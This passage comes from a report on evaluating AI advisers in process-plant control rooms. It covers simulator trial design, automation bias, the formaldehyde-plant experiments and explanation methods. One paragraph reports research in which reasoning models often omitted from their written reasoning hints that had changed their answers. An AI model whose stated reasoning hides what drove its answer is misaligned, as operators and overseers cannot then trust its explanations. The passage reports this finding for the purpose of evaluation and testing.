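Crew B: 4 × 50 + 27 = 227

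Crew B has the smaller loss whenever following wrong advice does more than 2.25 times as much harm as rejecting right advice, so the exact ratio matters little here. The company should still set the ratio separately for each kind of upset, because rejecting right advice can also be disastrous if the operator has no other way to find the fault.

The comparison also depends on how much of the plant's advice is wrong. Crew A follows 60% of wrong advice and rejects 5% of right advice, while crew B follows 20% and rejects 15%. If these rates stayed the same, crew A would have the smaller loss only when less than about 0.5% of the advice was wrong.

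Crew B could have got its result just by being more sceptical of everything. To check this, analysts can borrow a measure from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general leaning towards one answer:

d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Crew A scores 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39, and crew B scores 1.04 + 0.84 = 1.88. Crew B is better at telling good advice from bad. A crew that only became more sceptical would keep the same d′.

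*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) uses predictive-power statistics to measure reliance decisions. Predictive power is usually the percentage of decisions of a given kind, such as following the advice, that were correct. Of the recommendations that crew A followed, 93% were right, compared with 97% for crew B. The crews look similar on this measure because 90% of all the advice was right, so the measure is a weak way to compare trials with different shares of wrong advice.

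All of these scores leave out what operators do when the adviser gives no warning, and whether they check before they act. Venger and Dozortsev include both in a computer model of an operator who receives warnings from an AI system. The simulated operator can stop the process, continue, or gather more information for a smaller penalty. Another setting controls how much the absence of a warning reassures the operator, and at its maximum the operator never stops the process without a warning. The best strategy depended on how fast the hazard developed and how often the AI raised false alarms or missed real threats. The model cannot show how real operators behave, but it does show why no single acceptance rate suits every plant. A trial should include faults that the adviser misses, and record each check and how long it took.

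### Designing the simulator trial

Participants should be experienced operators of the kind of plant being assessed. Lee and See report a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did. A trial with students could therefore underestimate misuse in a control room.

Some operators, chosen at random, should face the same upsets without the AI, using only the usual alarms and procedures. Without this group, nobody can tell whether the advice caused a mistake. If the nitrogen supply fails and the AI wrongly identifies the valve as the cause, some operators would have made that mistake anyway. The advice should be held responsible only for how much more often operators make the mistake with the AI than without it.

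In another design, operators give their own judgement before they see the advice. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) used this design in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, recruiting 90 people online for each of two experiments about landing a probe on Mars. The participants assessed a proposed trajectory, saw the AI's assessment and then made a final decision, so the researchers could see when the AI changed somebody's mind. However, committing to a judgement first may make people think harder about the evidence, so the trial may overstate how well operators will judge when to rely on the advice unless the real console also requires a first judgement. The participants also had no time limit, and in one experiment the AI was wrong in 40% of the scenarios.

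Seeded errors need to be much rarer than that, because operators who keep seeing bad advice will soon learn to doubt it. They also need to be plausible, and the software's own mistakes in testing, such as the formaldehyde system's wrong valve diagnosis, are a good source. Something on the screens must contradict each error, because otherwise operators could catch it only by luck. Operators should know that the advice may be wrong, but not when, and a debriefing should correct anything false they have learned about the plant.

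Rare errors make a trial long. Crew B followed 4 of 20 seeded errors, which is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 44%. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, a company needs 1,200 recommendations to include 60 seeded errors, or 40 for each of 30 operators. At ten minutes per upset, each operator spends almost seven hours in the simulator. At the more realistic rate of one in 50, each would spend nearly 17 hours. Plants that use the same adviser could share the work if their equipment and training are similar.

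Operators should encounter some of the seeded errors during an alarm flood. Parasuraman and Riley list workload among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation, and an operator handling one alarm has time for checks that would be impossible with thirty. Seeding comparable errors under light and heavy load shows how many of those checks operators still make when they are busy.

The company should also decide before the first session which measure will determine the outcome, what cost ratio to use and when to exclude a session. Otherwise, a supplier with crew A's results could advertise 179 correct decisions, and a supplier with crew B's could advertise the low loss. Independent assessors should hold the written plan so that nobody can revise it after seeing the results.

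### How reliance changes with repeated use

An operator may use an adviser quite differently on the hundredth day than on the first. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, July 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 examined how people's behaviour changes as they use the algorithm.

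Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, which are easiest to see with invented figures. Suppose a trial has several sessions, and in the last one four groups of operators handle these shares of upsets correctly:

| Advice in earlier sessions | Advice in the last session | Upsets handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 80% |
| No | Yes | 90% |
| Yes | Yes | 84% |
| Yes | No | 74% |

The immediate effect is the gain from getting advice for the first time, here 10 percentage points. A one-off trial would have shown only this effect. The habituation effect is the difference between people who are used to the advice and people who have just received it, here a loss of 6 points. These two effects add up to the global effect, a gain of 4 points over operators who have never had advice. The skilling effect is the difference between people who have just lost the advice and people who never had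 it, here a loss of 6 points, which would mean that operators had become worse at working alone.

The right remedy depends on the signs of these effects. If advice does harm at first but helps after practice, operators should practice in the simulator before using the system on the plant. If the benefit fades, operators may be following all the advice or ignoring all of it, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which. Seeded errors can also help distinguish the two, because operators who follow everything will accept more of the wrong advice, while those who ignore everything will reject more of the right advice.

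Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to estimate all four effects over time. Some people always have the advice, some never do, and others start or stop at different times. This avoids a flaw in trials that randomly decide, for each upset, whether the same person gets advice. In those trials, the advice may already have changed people's habits when they make "unaided" decisions, and they make aided decisions with less exposure to the advice than they would have in normal use.

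The design needs many participants. In simulations of growing automation bias, it needed at least about 175 decision-makers to estimate the overall benefit more accurately than the upset-by-upset design, and more than 3,600 when earlier exposure had a weaker influence. A single plant has far fewer operators, so it could run only the four groups in the table, by training half of its operators with the advice and half without, then switching half of each group in the last session. Forty operators would give ten per group, enough to reveal a large loss of skill but not a small one.

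Two of Wang and Baiocchi's assumptions also fit control rooms badly. The first is that participants do not influence one another. Operators on the same shift talk about the adviser, so it may be better to assign whole crews to a group. The second is that the algorithm stays the same throughout and gives a single recommendation. A company can freeze the software version for the trial, but their method still does not cover a language model that answers free-form questions.

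Another problem with their model of automation bias is that it scores every correct decision equally. Suppose that the advice is right 90% of the time, each decision has two options, and operators gradually become 20 percentage points more likely to agree with the advice. Per 100 decisions, they follow 18 more right recommendations and 2 more wrong ones, so they make 16 more correct decisions. But if following a wrong recommendation does 50 times as much harm as following a right one prevents, the change prevents 18 units of harm and causes 100. Assessors should therefore calculate the four effects separately for seeded errors, as well as for all upsets.

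### Workload, situation awareness, trust and gaze

Decision scores show that operators followed wrong advice but not why, so researchers usually also measure the operator's state. These measures are useful but easy to misread.

The standard measure of workload is NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index. After a task, operators rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. The score is usually an average of the six ratings, sometimes weighted by their importance to the task. The average can hide changes in individual ratings, for example if advice reduces effort by 20 points but raises frustration by 20. A low score is also ambiguous, because an operator who never checks the advice has less to do. If workload falls and operators also follow more seeded errors, they may be checking the advice less.

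Situation awareness has several competing measures. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate the situation's demands on their attention (D), the attention they had available (S) and their understanding (U). The score is

SA = U − (D − S)

SART is easy to administer and does not interrupt operators, but they cannot rate what they failed to notice. An operator who believes the adviser's wrong valve diagnosis may report excellent understanding. The formula also combines awareness with workload, so advice that makes an upset feel less demanding raises the score even if the operator understands no more about the plant.

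The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests operators' knowledge directly. Experimenters freeze the simulator without warning, blank the screens and ask questions, such as what the tank pressure is, why it is falling and what it will be in five minutes. They compare the answers with the simulator's records, which reveals mistakes even when the operator is confident. But the freeze interrupts the upset, and blanking the screens makes SAGAT partly a memory test. An operator who could have looked up the pressure in a second may score as unaware. Repeated questions can also teach operators what to watch.

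With the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulator keeps running and the screens stay on. The operator first signals readiness for a question, and a long delay suggests a high workload. The time the operator then takes to answer correctly measures awareness, on the theory that someone who understands the situation knows either the answer or where to look. The questions add work, though, and the busiest operators may not answer them. A question about nitrogen supply can even reveal the fault that the adviser missed. It would be safer to use SAGAT and SPAM in sessions that do not supply the main count of seeded errors.

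Trust scales measure how far operators agree with statements such as "the system is reliable". A high score is good only if the system is in fact reliable, and a single score for the whole system cannot show whether operators trust it more for some faults than for others. It is more useful to ask operators how many of the system's next ten diagnoses of a failed valve, or of a failed sensor, they expect to be right. The company can compare each answer with the system's test results for that fault, and ask again after the operator has seen an error.

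Eye-tracking glasses record where operators look and for how long. The most relevant result is whether an operator looked at the contradicting evidence before acting on a seeded error, so researchers should mark that part of the screen in advance. Gaze is imperfect evidence of checking, because people can look at a reading without taking it in, and the equipment can lose its calibration during a long session. If operators have to open a page to see the evidence, the control system's log can show whether they opened it and is cheaper than eye tracking. If operators look at the nitrogen supply pressure and still follow the wrong valve advice, they may need a clearer display or better training in what the reading means. If they never look, it is more likely that they lack time or accept the advice out of habit.

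## What control-room experiments have found

At least seven publications describe how people used AI advice on the simulated formaldehyde plant, but all of them draw on the same 92 volunteers, so a supplier who cites several is citing one experiment. The experiment is still useful because the researchers measured the same people's speed, outcomes, workload, awareness and trust, and the results were not consistent across these measures.

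### How the trial ran

The volunteers in *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) were students from universities in Turin and Dublin, with a mean age of 25. Of the four groups, the last two differed only in whether they had the AI's suggestions, so comparing them shows the AI's effect.

The group without the AI had 23 people and the group with it had 25. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) gives the same group sizes but a total of 47 instead of 48. On a scale of 1 to 5, both groups on average rated their familiarity with the process industry at 3 and with control rooms at 2.

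Each volunteer spent about an hour in training and another hour on three upsets of 15 to 18 minutes each. In the first, the nitrogen control on the methanol tank failed, and in the second, the nitrogen supply failed. In the third, a temperature control failed in the heat-recovery section, which threatened to overheat the reactor and set off an alarm flood. Everyone faced the upsets in this order, which is fair to both groups but makes it hard to tell whether a result in the last upset reflects its difficulty or the volunteers' tiredness.

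### Faster action, similar outcomes

Mietkiewicz and colleagues timed how long people took to make their first control action, such as switching the nitrogen valve to manual, and how long they took to enter the correct setting. The p-value in the last column is the chance of a difference at least this large if the advice had no effect:

| Upset | Action | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
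| Nitrogen control fails | First action | 276 s | 107 s | below 0.01 |
| | Correct setting | 339 s | 259 s | 0.07 |
| Nitrogen supply fails | First action | 267 s | 63 s | below 0.01 |
| | Correct setting | 361 s | 155 s | below 0.01 |
| Reactor upset with alarm flood | First action | 190 s | 117 s | 0.14 |
| | Correct setting | 788 s | 680 s | 0.08 |

The AI group was faster on every line, and in the two nitrogen upsets it began 2.5 to 3.5 minutes sooner. When a tank is losing pressure, that extra time could allow operators to correct the problem and avoid a shutdown.

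The gain came almost entirely from starting earlier. When the nitrogen supply failed, both groups took a little over 90 seconds to get from the first action to the correct setting. When the nitrogen control failed, the AI group took about 152 seconds and the other group 63. The AI group may have spent some of the extra time following the system's revised values, but there is no sign in these figures that the advice made people quicker once they had begun.

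The AI group had a head start because the suggestion box names the fault before the alarm sounds, which gave the group an earlier warning as well as better information. An anomaly detector that only directed operators to the nitrogen flow might have produced much of the same gain. The trial had no group with such a detector. A plant company that runs its own trial should add that group, since a detector is simpler to build and check than an adviser.

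Response times also varied widely between people. In the failed-supply upset, the AI group took a mean of 63 seconds to make a first action, with a standard deviation of 84 seconds. A spread that wide usually means most people acted almost at once and a few took several minutes, perhaps because they had not seen the suggestion.

Acting sooner did not clearly lead to a better result for the plant. Abbas and colleagues classified each run as ending in a safe state, with air in the tank, with a plant shutdown or with an overheated reactor, and the two groups' results were nearly the same. The AI group recovered from the critical alarm sooner, set off fewer alarms, opened fewer screens and chose settings closer to those in the written procedure. These comparisons come from a chart of averages, without a p-value for each, and some of them overlap. Also, people who act before the pressure has fallen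 far will see fewer alarms.

The researchers also graded each run's "overall performance" by ranking the runs by recovery time. The fastest quarter counted as optimal, the next quarter as good and the slower half as poor. The grade does not measure safety, because half of the runs would be graded poor even if every volunteer had saved the plant. An earlier preprint by Abbas and colleagues reported better overall performance in the group without AI, but the published version reports it in the group with AI. The published version fits the other evidence better. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found a clear advantage for the AI group when the nitrogen control failed (p below 0.01), a borderline advantage when the supply failed (p = 0.05) and none in the reactor upset (p = 1.00).

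### Why the advice helped less in the alarm flood

The advice helped people least during the alarm flood. According to Abbas and colleagues, the AI group's settings became less accurate and its reported workload rose. The kind of advice may be part of the reason. For the tank, the neural network recommended a nitrogen flow that a person could enter and leave for a while. For the reactor, its recommended cooling temperature kept swinging, so a person had to keep entering new values while also attending to dozens of alarms.

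Abbas and colleagues conclude that either full automation or an operator working by hand should handle such an upset. A cheaper option is to redesign the advice so that it changes less often, even if each value is slightly worse. A plant company can check for this problem before involving operators by replaying an upset and counting how many times a minute the recommended value changes.

The volunteers also did not behave as the trial's designers expected. During the reactor upset, a supervisor told each volunteer to concentrate on the reactor alarm and leave the others. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that nobody managed it. A box in the corner of a support screen is unlikely to hold people's attention on one alarm if a supervisor's direct instruction could not.

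Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend that operators use AI advice when they don't have time to work through the procedures, and follow the procedures when they do. Their results only partly support this recommendation, though the reasoning is sensible. The advice saved time in the two simpler upsets, where one fault needed one main correction. In the upset with the most time pressure, none of the measured differences in speed was statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

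### Did the AI group understand less?

This trial's most quoted finding, that advice lowered situation awareness, rests on one of two measures. The AI group scored lower on SPAM, in which participants answer questions during the task. On SART, a self-rating questionnaire, the groups did not differ significantly on any of the ten items.

Abbas and colleagues wrongly state in their abstract that awareness increased with the AI. They report in their results and discussion that it fell on both measures. The preprint contains the same contradiction.

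The lower SPAM score needs careful reading too. The usual version of SPAM times how quickly a person gives a correct answer. In this trial, as Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, explain, the researchers listened to each spoken answer and gave it a mark from 1 to 5. They also had different questions for the two groups, here shortened:

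| Stage | Question without AI | Question with AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Which alarm needs checking first, and why? | What is the AI support about? | Lower with AI (p below 0.01) |
| Planning | Why did this alarm sound, and what will you do? | What was the suggestion, and was it clear what to do and why? | No significant difference |
| Intervention | What will now change in the system, and why? | The same | Lower with AI (p below 0.01) |

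The monitoring result is almost useless as a comparison because one group had to choose between two alarms and give a reason, while the other had to describe a piece of software. A low mark for describing the software might mean only that the volunteer had not read the suggestion box, perhaps because they were watching the plant.

The intervention result is stronger, because both groups heard the same question. If people who had just followed the advice were less able to predict its effect, that is a loss of understanding, and it would matter as soon as the plant responded unexpectedly. But the groups heard the question at different times. The researchers questioned most volunteers at around minutes 6, 8 and 12. They questioned the AI group straight after particular actions, starting as early as minute 2 for some of them. Volunteers questioned early in an upset have less experience of how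 the tank behaves. The researchers must also have known which group they were marking, since they read each group some different questions, and their expectations could have influenced the marks.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on the system and so learned less about the upset. But within the AI group, the volunteers who kept closest to the recommended values tended to have higher awareness scores, according to Abbas and colleagues. If over-reliance reduced awareness, they should have had the lowest scores. The different questions may also explain this pattern, because someone who follows a suggestion can easily say what it was.

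The trial gives a company reason to suspect that AI advice reduces understanding, but no usable estimate of how much. A repeat could fairly easily improve on it by asking both groups the same questions about the plant at the same points in the upset, and by having someone who does not know which group gave each answer mark the transcripts, with any mention of the AI removed.

### Workload and physical signs of stress

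Mietkiewicz and colleagues state in their abstract that the system can reduce cognitive workload. However, overall scores on the NASA-TLX questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.59 on one test and 0.21 on another). Of the six ratings behind the overall score, only frustration was significantly lower with the AI (p = 0.04 and 0.02). If the six ratings were independent, there would be about a one in four chance of at least one p-value falling below 0.05 by luck alone. Lower frustration is a plausible benefit, but it is not the same as lower cognitive workload.

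The evidence from physical measurements is similarly weak. In the 2024 analysis, the AI group had a lower average heart rate, a borderline significant difference that Mietkiewicz and colleagues took as a hint of lower stress. The analysis covered 14 people without the AI and 17 with it, and did not adjust for each person's normal heart rate.

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, reanalysed data from 41 of the volunteers, correcting for each person's baseline where they could. The difference in pulse was no longer close to significant (p = 0.148). Neither skin temperature (p = 0.633) nor skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, differed between the groups. Only pupil size differed, and it was smaller in the AI group (p = 0.003). Pupils widen with mental effort, so the researchers took this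 as strong evidence that the advice made the task less demanding.

That conclusion is too strong. The statistics imply about 91 pupil readings, so most people contributed several, one from each upset, but the analysis treats each reading as if it came from a different person. At the extreme, if each person's readings were identical, the p-value for the same difference would be about 0.09. The true value is probably between that and the reported one. Pupils also respond to light, and the two groups were looking at different parts of the screens, so differences in brightness could have affected the readings.

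Even a real drop in mental effort would be as ambiguous as a low workload score, because it could mean either that the AI helped operators or that they paid less attention. Abbas and colleagues allow for both readings when they describe the AI group as perhaps finding the task "less demanding or engaging". Testing whether operators notice seeded errors could distinguish between the two, but measuring pupil size cannot.

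### Trust, and what people did with the advice

The volunteers in the AI group rated their trust in the system after the last upset. Those with higher trust had made their first control action sooner, and this was one of the few links that remained statistically significant after Abbas and colleagues corrected for the large number of comparisons. This does not show that trust made people faster, because they gave the ratings afterwards and may have trusted the system more if its advice had worked well for them.

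Operators can report trusting an AI system they barely used, so a supplier's survey could count them as satisfied users. One volunteer worked from the written procedures, mostly ignored the AI's values and failed to control the upset, yet gave the system a higher trust score than a volunteer who had followed it closely and recovered quickly. Abbas and colleagues think the first volunteer had concluded, too late, that the advice would have worked.

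Many others also kept to the procedures. Observers in the study by Amazu and colleagues noted that some volunteers used the AI only when they ran out of time to read, and that several did not notice its suggestion at first. Some tried to follow the AI and the on-screen procedure together. The two overlapped but did not match step for step, and when they seemed to disagree, people became confused, did worse and then stopped using the AI. Often there was no real disagreement, because the AI leaves out steps that it treats as unnecessary. A plant company could avoid much of this confusion by having the AI refer to numbered steps in the existing procedure, so that the operator can see which ones it has skipped.

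The difference between the groups is therefore the effect of having the advice available. The effect of following it could be larger. Availability is more relevant to a company deciding whether to buy a system, because operators in real plants will also ignore some advice.

Based on their observations, Amazu and colleagues recommend that the system hide its suggestions until the operator asks for them, so that people use their own judgement first. This might protect understanding, but it would also remove the head start, which was the clearest benefit in the trial. A compromise would be to show at once that something is wrong with the nitrogen flow, but to show the diagnosis and the recommended setting only when the operator presses a button. The trial did not include this design, so it would need separate testing.

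### Evidence from nuclear simulators

The 2012 nuclear study by Hsieh and colleagues, mentioned earlier, offers a partial comparison. Students who had passed a qualification test chose procedures with or without software that matched the symptoms against a database and filtered out irrelevant information. According to Abbas and colleagues, the software cut errors and decision time by a quarter each and raised accuracy by 18%.

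If these percentages are relative changes in the same set of decisions, the students chose wrongly about 42% of the time without help and 31% of the time with it. That is an improvement, but a plant should not rely on a tool that still leaves nearly a third of choices wrong. The students also reported less mental workload, but Mietkiewicz and colleagues point out that the study did not measure situation awareness.

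The nuclear result looks better than the formaldehyde one partly because the task was narrower. Choosing a procedure has a right answer that the experimenters can check immediately, and the student does not have to control a plant afterwards. Both experiments suggest that software helps people find faults faster, but the formaldehyde trial also suggests that a faster start does not guarantee a better outcome.

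Abbas and colleagues also describe a system by Kang and Lee (2022) for the first minutes of a nuclear emergency, which reduced the number of operator tasks by 95% in scenario tests. This figure is a measure of reduced workload, though a supplier could present it as a safety result. Operators may also have learned something about the plant from the tasks that were removed.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

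None of these results shows how people behave when the advice is wrong. The best-known experiments on that question come from aviation and medicine. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some of them with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The students with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to announce, and followed its wrong instructions even when instruments they knew to be completely reliable contradicted it.

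Professionals do this as well as students. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists a set of breast X-rays with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI, and made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were much less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

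A control room differs from both settings. Unlike a radiologist, the operator gets feedback from the plant within minutes and can reverse many mistakes before they do harm. But the radiologists could give each image their full attention, while an operator in an upset has to deal with several alarms at once. The share of wrong advice that operators follow could be higher or lower than in medicine, and a plant company has no good reason to assume it is small.

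*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments covering a wider range of tasks. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, as operators do when they receive a recommendation. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better.

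The formaldehyde plant probably belongs to the second kind. In the simulations by Abbas and colleagues, the neural network brought the plant back to normal when it acted alone, and volunteers who strayed further from its values took longer to recover. These results don't justify removing the operator, because the system's designers had prepared it for the upsets tested. In an upset outside its model, the operator would do better than the system, and the result would depend on whether the operator noticed that the model no longer applied. A trial should therefore include some faults that the system handles well and some that it does not, and report how the operator, the software and the two together perform on each kind.

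### What transfers to a real plant

Some of the findings should carry over to experienced crews. An earlier warning gives them more time too. They can also overlook a suggestion box, and they have more reason than students to object when the advice seems to contradict a procedure they know well.

The benefits may be smaller for experienced operators than for volunteers with an hour of training, because people who know a plant may need less help to find a fault. They may also use the help less. Abbas and colleagues noticed that volunteers with more industry experience tended to prefer the written procedures, while those with the least preferred the AI. This came from six selected people, far too few to establish a pattern, but a company could easily find that its best operators ignore the system while its newest ones depend on it. It should therefore report the results of its own trial separately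 for experienced and new operators.

The volunteers also knew that something would go wrong within minutes. On a real night shift, the operator may have waited months for an upset and seen dozens of unimportant suggestions in the meantime. One hour in a simulator cannot reproduce the habits this creates, whether accepting every suggestion or no longer looking at them.

The most serious limit is that the researchers treated the network's recommended values as ideal and scored volunteers partly on how closely they followed those values. A volunteer who sensibly rejected a bad value would therefore have lost marks. The system briefly misdiagnosed the failed nitrogen supply, but the published results do not separate the people who acted on the misdiagnosis from those who waited.

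The earlier break-even calculation therefore still lacks its most important input, the share of wrong advice that operators follow. It also assumed that correct advice prevents more than half of the operator's failures, and a trial in which both groups had similar outcomes gives little support for so large a benefit.

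## Deciding what the system must disclose, and to whom

Suppliers often respond to worries about wrong advice by adding explanations to the system's recommendations. An explanation may help an operator spot a bad recommendation, but it may also make a bad recommendation more convincing, and it takes time to read. Engineers, investigators and regulators also need information about the system.

Engineers use "transparent" in two opposite senses, as Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*. In computer networks, a transparent component is one that users never notice, whereas in human factors it is one whose workings they can see. A supplier who promises a transparent system should therefore specify who will be able to see what.

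In their review of 48 articles, Theis and colleagues found that developers need information about a model's internal operation, while end users need information about its results and behaviour. The engineering body IEEE has a longer list of audiences in its standard on transparent autonomous systems: users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers or expert witnesses, and the public. A plant company can work out what to disclose from the decision each person has to make:

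| Recipient | Decision | Time available | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether to follow this recommendation | Seconds to minutes | The reason, the confidence and the consequence |
| Engineer | Whether the system suits this plant | Days or weeks | Limits and failure modes |
| Investigator | What happened, and why | Weeks or months | A complete record |
| Regulator | Whether the company has controlled the risk | Weeks or months | Evidence, including failures |
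| Plant company | Whether to keep using the system | Hours | Notice of faults from the supplier |

### What the operator can use within seconds

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, sort the operator's information into three levels. The levels follow the three parts of situation awareness. For the failed nitrogen control, the display might read:

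| Level | Question | Display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the system doing? | Methanol tank: set nitrogen valve to manual, 5.6 m³/h |
| 2 | Why? | Control is on automatic but flow is low. Valve fault likely (70%), supply failure possible (25%) |
| 3 | What does it expect? | Flow should rise within 10 seconds. If not, check the nitrogen supply |

The percentages are invented. Chen and colleagues place uncertainty about predictions at level 3, but the operator can most easily use the odds of a rival diagnosis when the system shows them next to its reasoning.

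An operator does not always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that the proposed action and its expected outcome may be enough when time is short. This makes sense for the tank, where the formaldehyde system at first mistook a failed supply for a faulty valve. The system's reason fitted the readings, so an operator had little chance of catching the error by studying that reason. If the system also predicts that the flow will rise, the operator only has to see that it has not.

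The display should also show how long the operator has to decide. Power-grid controllers use a "last time to decide", which Mussi and colleagues define as the deadline minus the time the action takes to work. If the tank will reach its pressure limit in six minutes and the backup supply takes two minutes to start, the operator has at most four minutes to decide.

The three levels make a good checklist, but the evidence for them is thin. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the tests of the model up to 2020, all on military decision aids, and concluded that it was too early to call the model validated. Designers had placed the same kind of information at different levels, and the effects on workload and situation awareness were mostly weak or absent. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reports one of the more favourable experiments. Participants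 watched for threats while monitoring a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. They understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its state better with all three levels than with two, and reported no extra workload. However, the choice of display explained only about 6% of the variation in comprehension scores, and also showing the robot's uncertainty brought no further gain.

### Interpretable models and explanations added afterwards

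The reason shown on the screen may not describe how the software reached its recommendation. An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can follow. In the formaldehyde system, an engineer can trace the permitted range of 4 to 7 through the influence diagram to the gas law. Nobody can trace the neural network's choice of 5.6 in this way, so any reason for it has to come from separate software that analyses the network from outside.

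One common tool, LIME, makes many small changes to the network's inputs, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results:

recommended flow ≈ 5.6 + a × (change in pressure) + b × (change in measured flow)

If a, the formula's coefficient for pressure, is large, the display gives pressure as the main reason. But the formula only approximates the network near the current readings. To separate the effects of pressure and flow, the tool has to test combinations that rarely occur in the tank, such as falling pressure with normal flow. The network may not have been trained on such combinations, so its responses to them reveal little about how it handles a real upset. If the tool tests only realistic combinations, pressure and flow fall together, and the tool cannot determine which of them the network used.

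Srivastava and colleagues add that small changes in the inputs can produce very different explanations. They also object that another popular method, SHAP, takes too long for urgent decisions. Exact SHAP compares all 2ⁿ combinations of n inputs, which is about a thousand for ten inputs and a million for twenty. Approximations are faster but introduce error.

An operator could also mistake the diagram's reasoning for the network's. The valve fault justifies only the range of 4 to 7, but "The valve has failed, so set 5.6" implies that it justifies the exact setting. A more accurate display would read "4 to 7 calculated from the tank model; 5.6 chosen by a trained network".

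Language models explain their answers fluently, which makes it harder to notice when an explanation omits something that affected the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are much less capable than those of late 2026, so the figures may not apply to a current product. A plant company can run a similar test by changing the reading that an explanation cites and checking whether the recommendation changes. It can also ask for less prose and more evidence, such as the structured record that Vyas and Mercangöz's rules required, which software can compare with the plant's data.

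CISA and its partner agencies wrote in December 2025 that whether explanation tools would be adequate for plants is an open question. They note that these tools exist to help AI developers understand a model, which is different from helping an operator during an upset. They advise exploring interpretable models or explanation tools where possible. For control-room advice, a company should probably prefer an interpretable model to an opaque one with an explanation tool whenever the two perform about equally well, because its engineers can then check the model's reason for the advice directly.

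### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three studies with the most relevant participants so far, licensed nuclear operators. The crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. In two of the studies, the screens showed the activity of local automation, such as the interlocks and controllers on individual components, and the crews performed better. In the other study, software carried out the procedures and reported its activity on dedicated displays, but the benefit did not appear.

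Like the local automation, an AI adviser leaves the operator in charge of the procedure. But it also interprets the whole upset, as the procedure software did, and its reasons are harder to check than the state of an interlock. The success with component displays is therefore weak support for explaining a diagnosis, but better support for showing plainly that the nitrogen control is on automatic and its valve is open.

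*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports that several reviews found that giving people more information can improve their use of automated advice without slowing them down or raising their reported workload. But Skraaning and colleagues mention a 2009 simulator experiment in which displays with more information overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 ship's navigators with a collision-avoidance system. Transparency improved the navigators' awareness without increasing their workload, but they needed longer to take in the system's reasoning. That delay matters when plant operators have to act quickly, such as when a tank is losing pressure.

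The 2024 paper's own experiment shows where the benefit comes from. For each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles with the help of an adviser that was right 75% of the time. For half of the missions, the display also showed the adviser's calculation, including the factors it had considered and their predicted effects:

| | Without the calculation | With the calculation |
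|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

One of the paper's tables has the first row the wrong way round. Students made better and faster decisions with the calculation, but almost all of the improvement came from accepting more of the right advice. The change in how they handled wrong advice (the second row) was not statistically significant, even though the display contained evidence of every error, such as a missing symbol for a factor that the adviser had overlooked. The students had up to 25 seconds, no alarms and no other task. An operator in an upset would have less chance of spotting a missing symbol.

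Other studies found that explanations did harm. In *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024), 90 people solved traffic-route problems with an AI, and those who received reasons for its advice behaved more complacently than those who did not. The paper cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people with more transparency rejected wrong advice less often and became worse at telling it from right advice.

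In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether those answers were correct or incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. None of these people were plant operators, but the result supports linking an assistant's answer to the numbered procedure step it came from.

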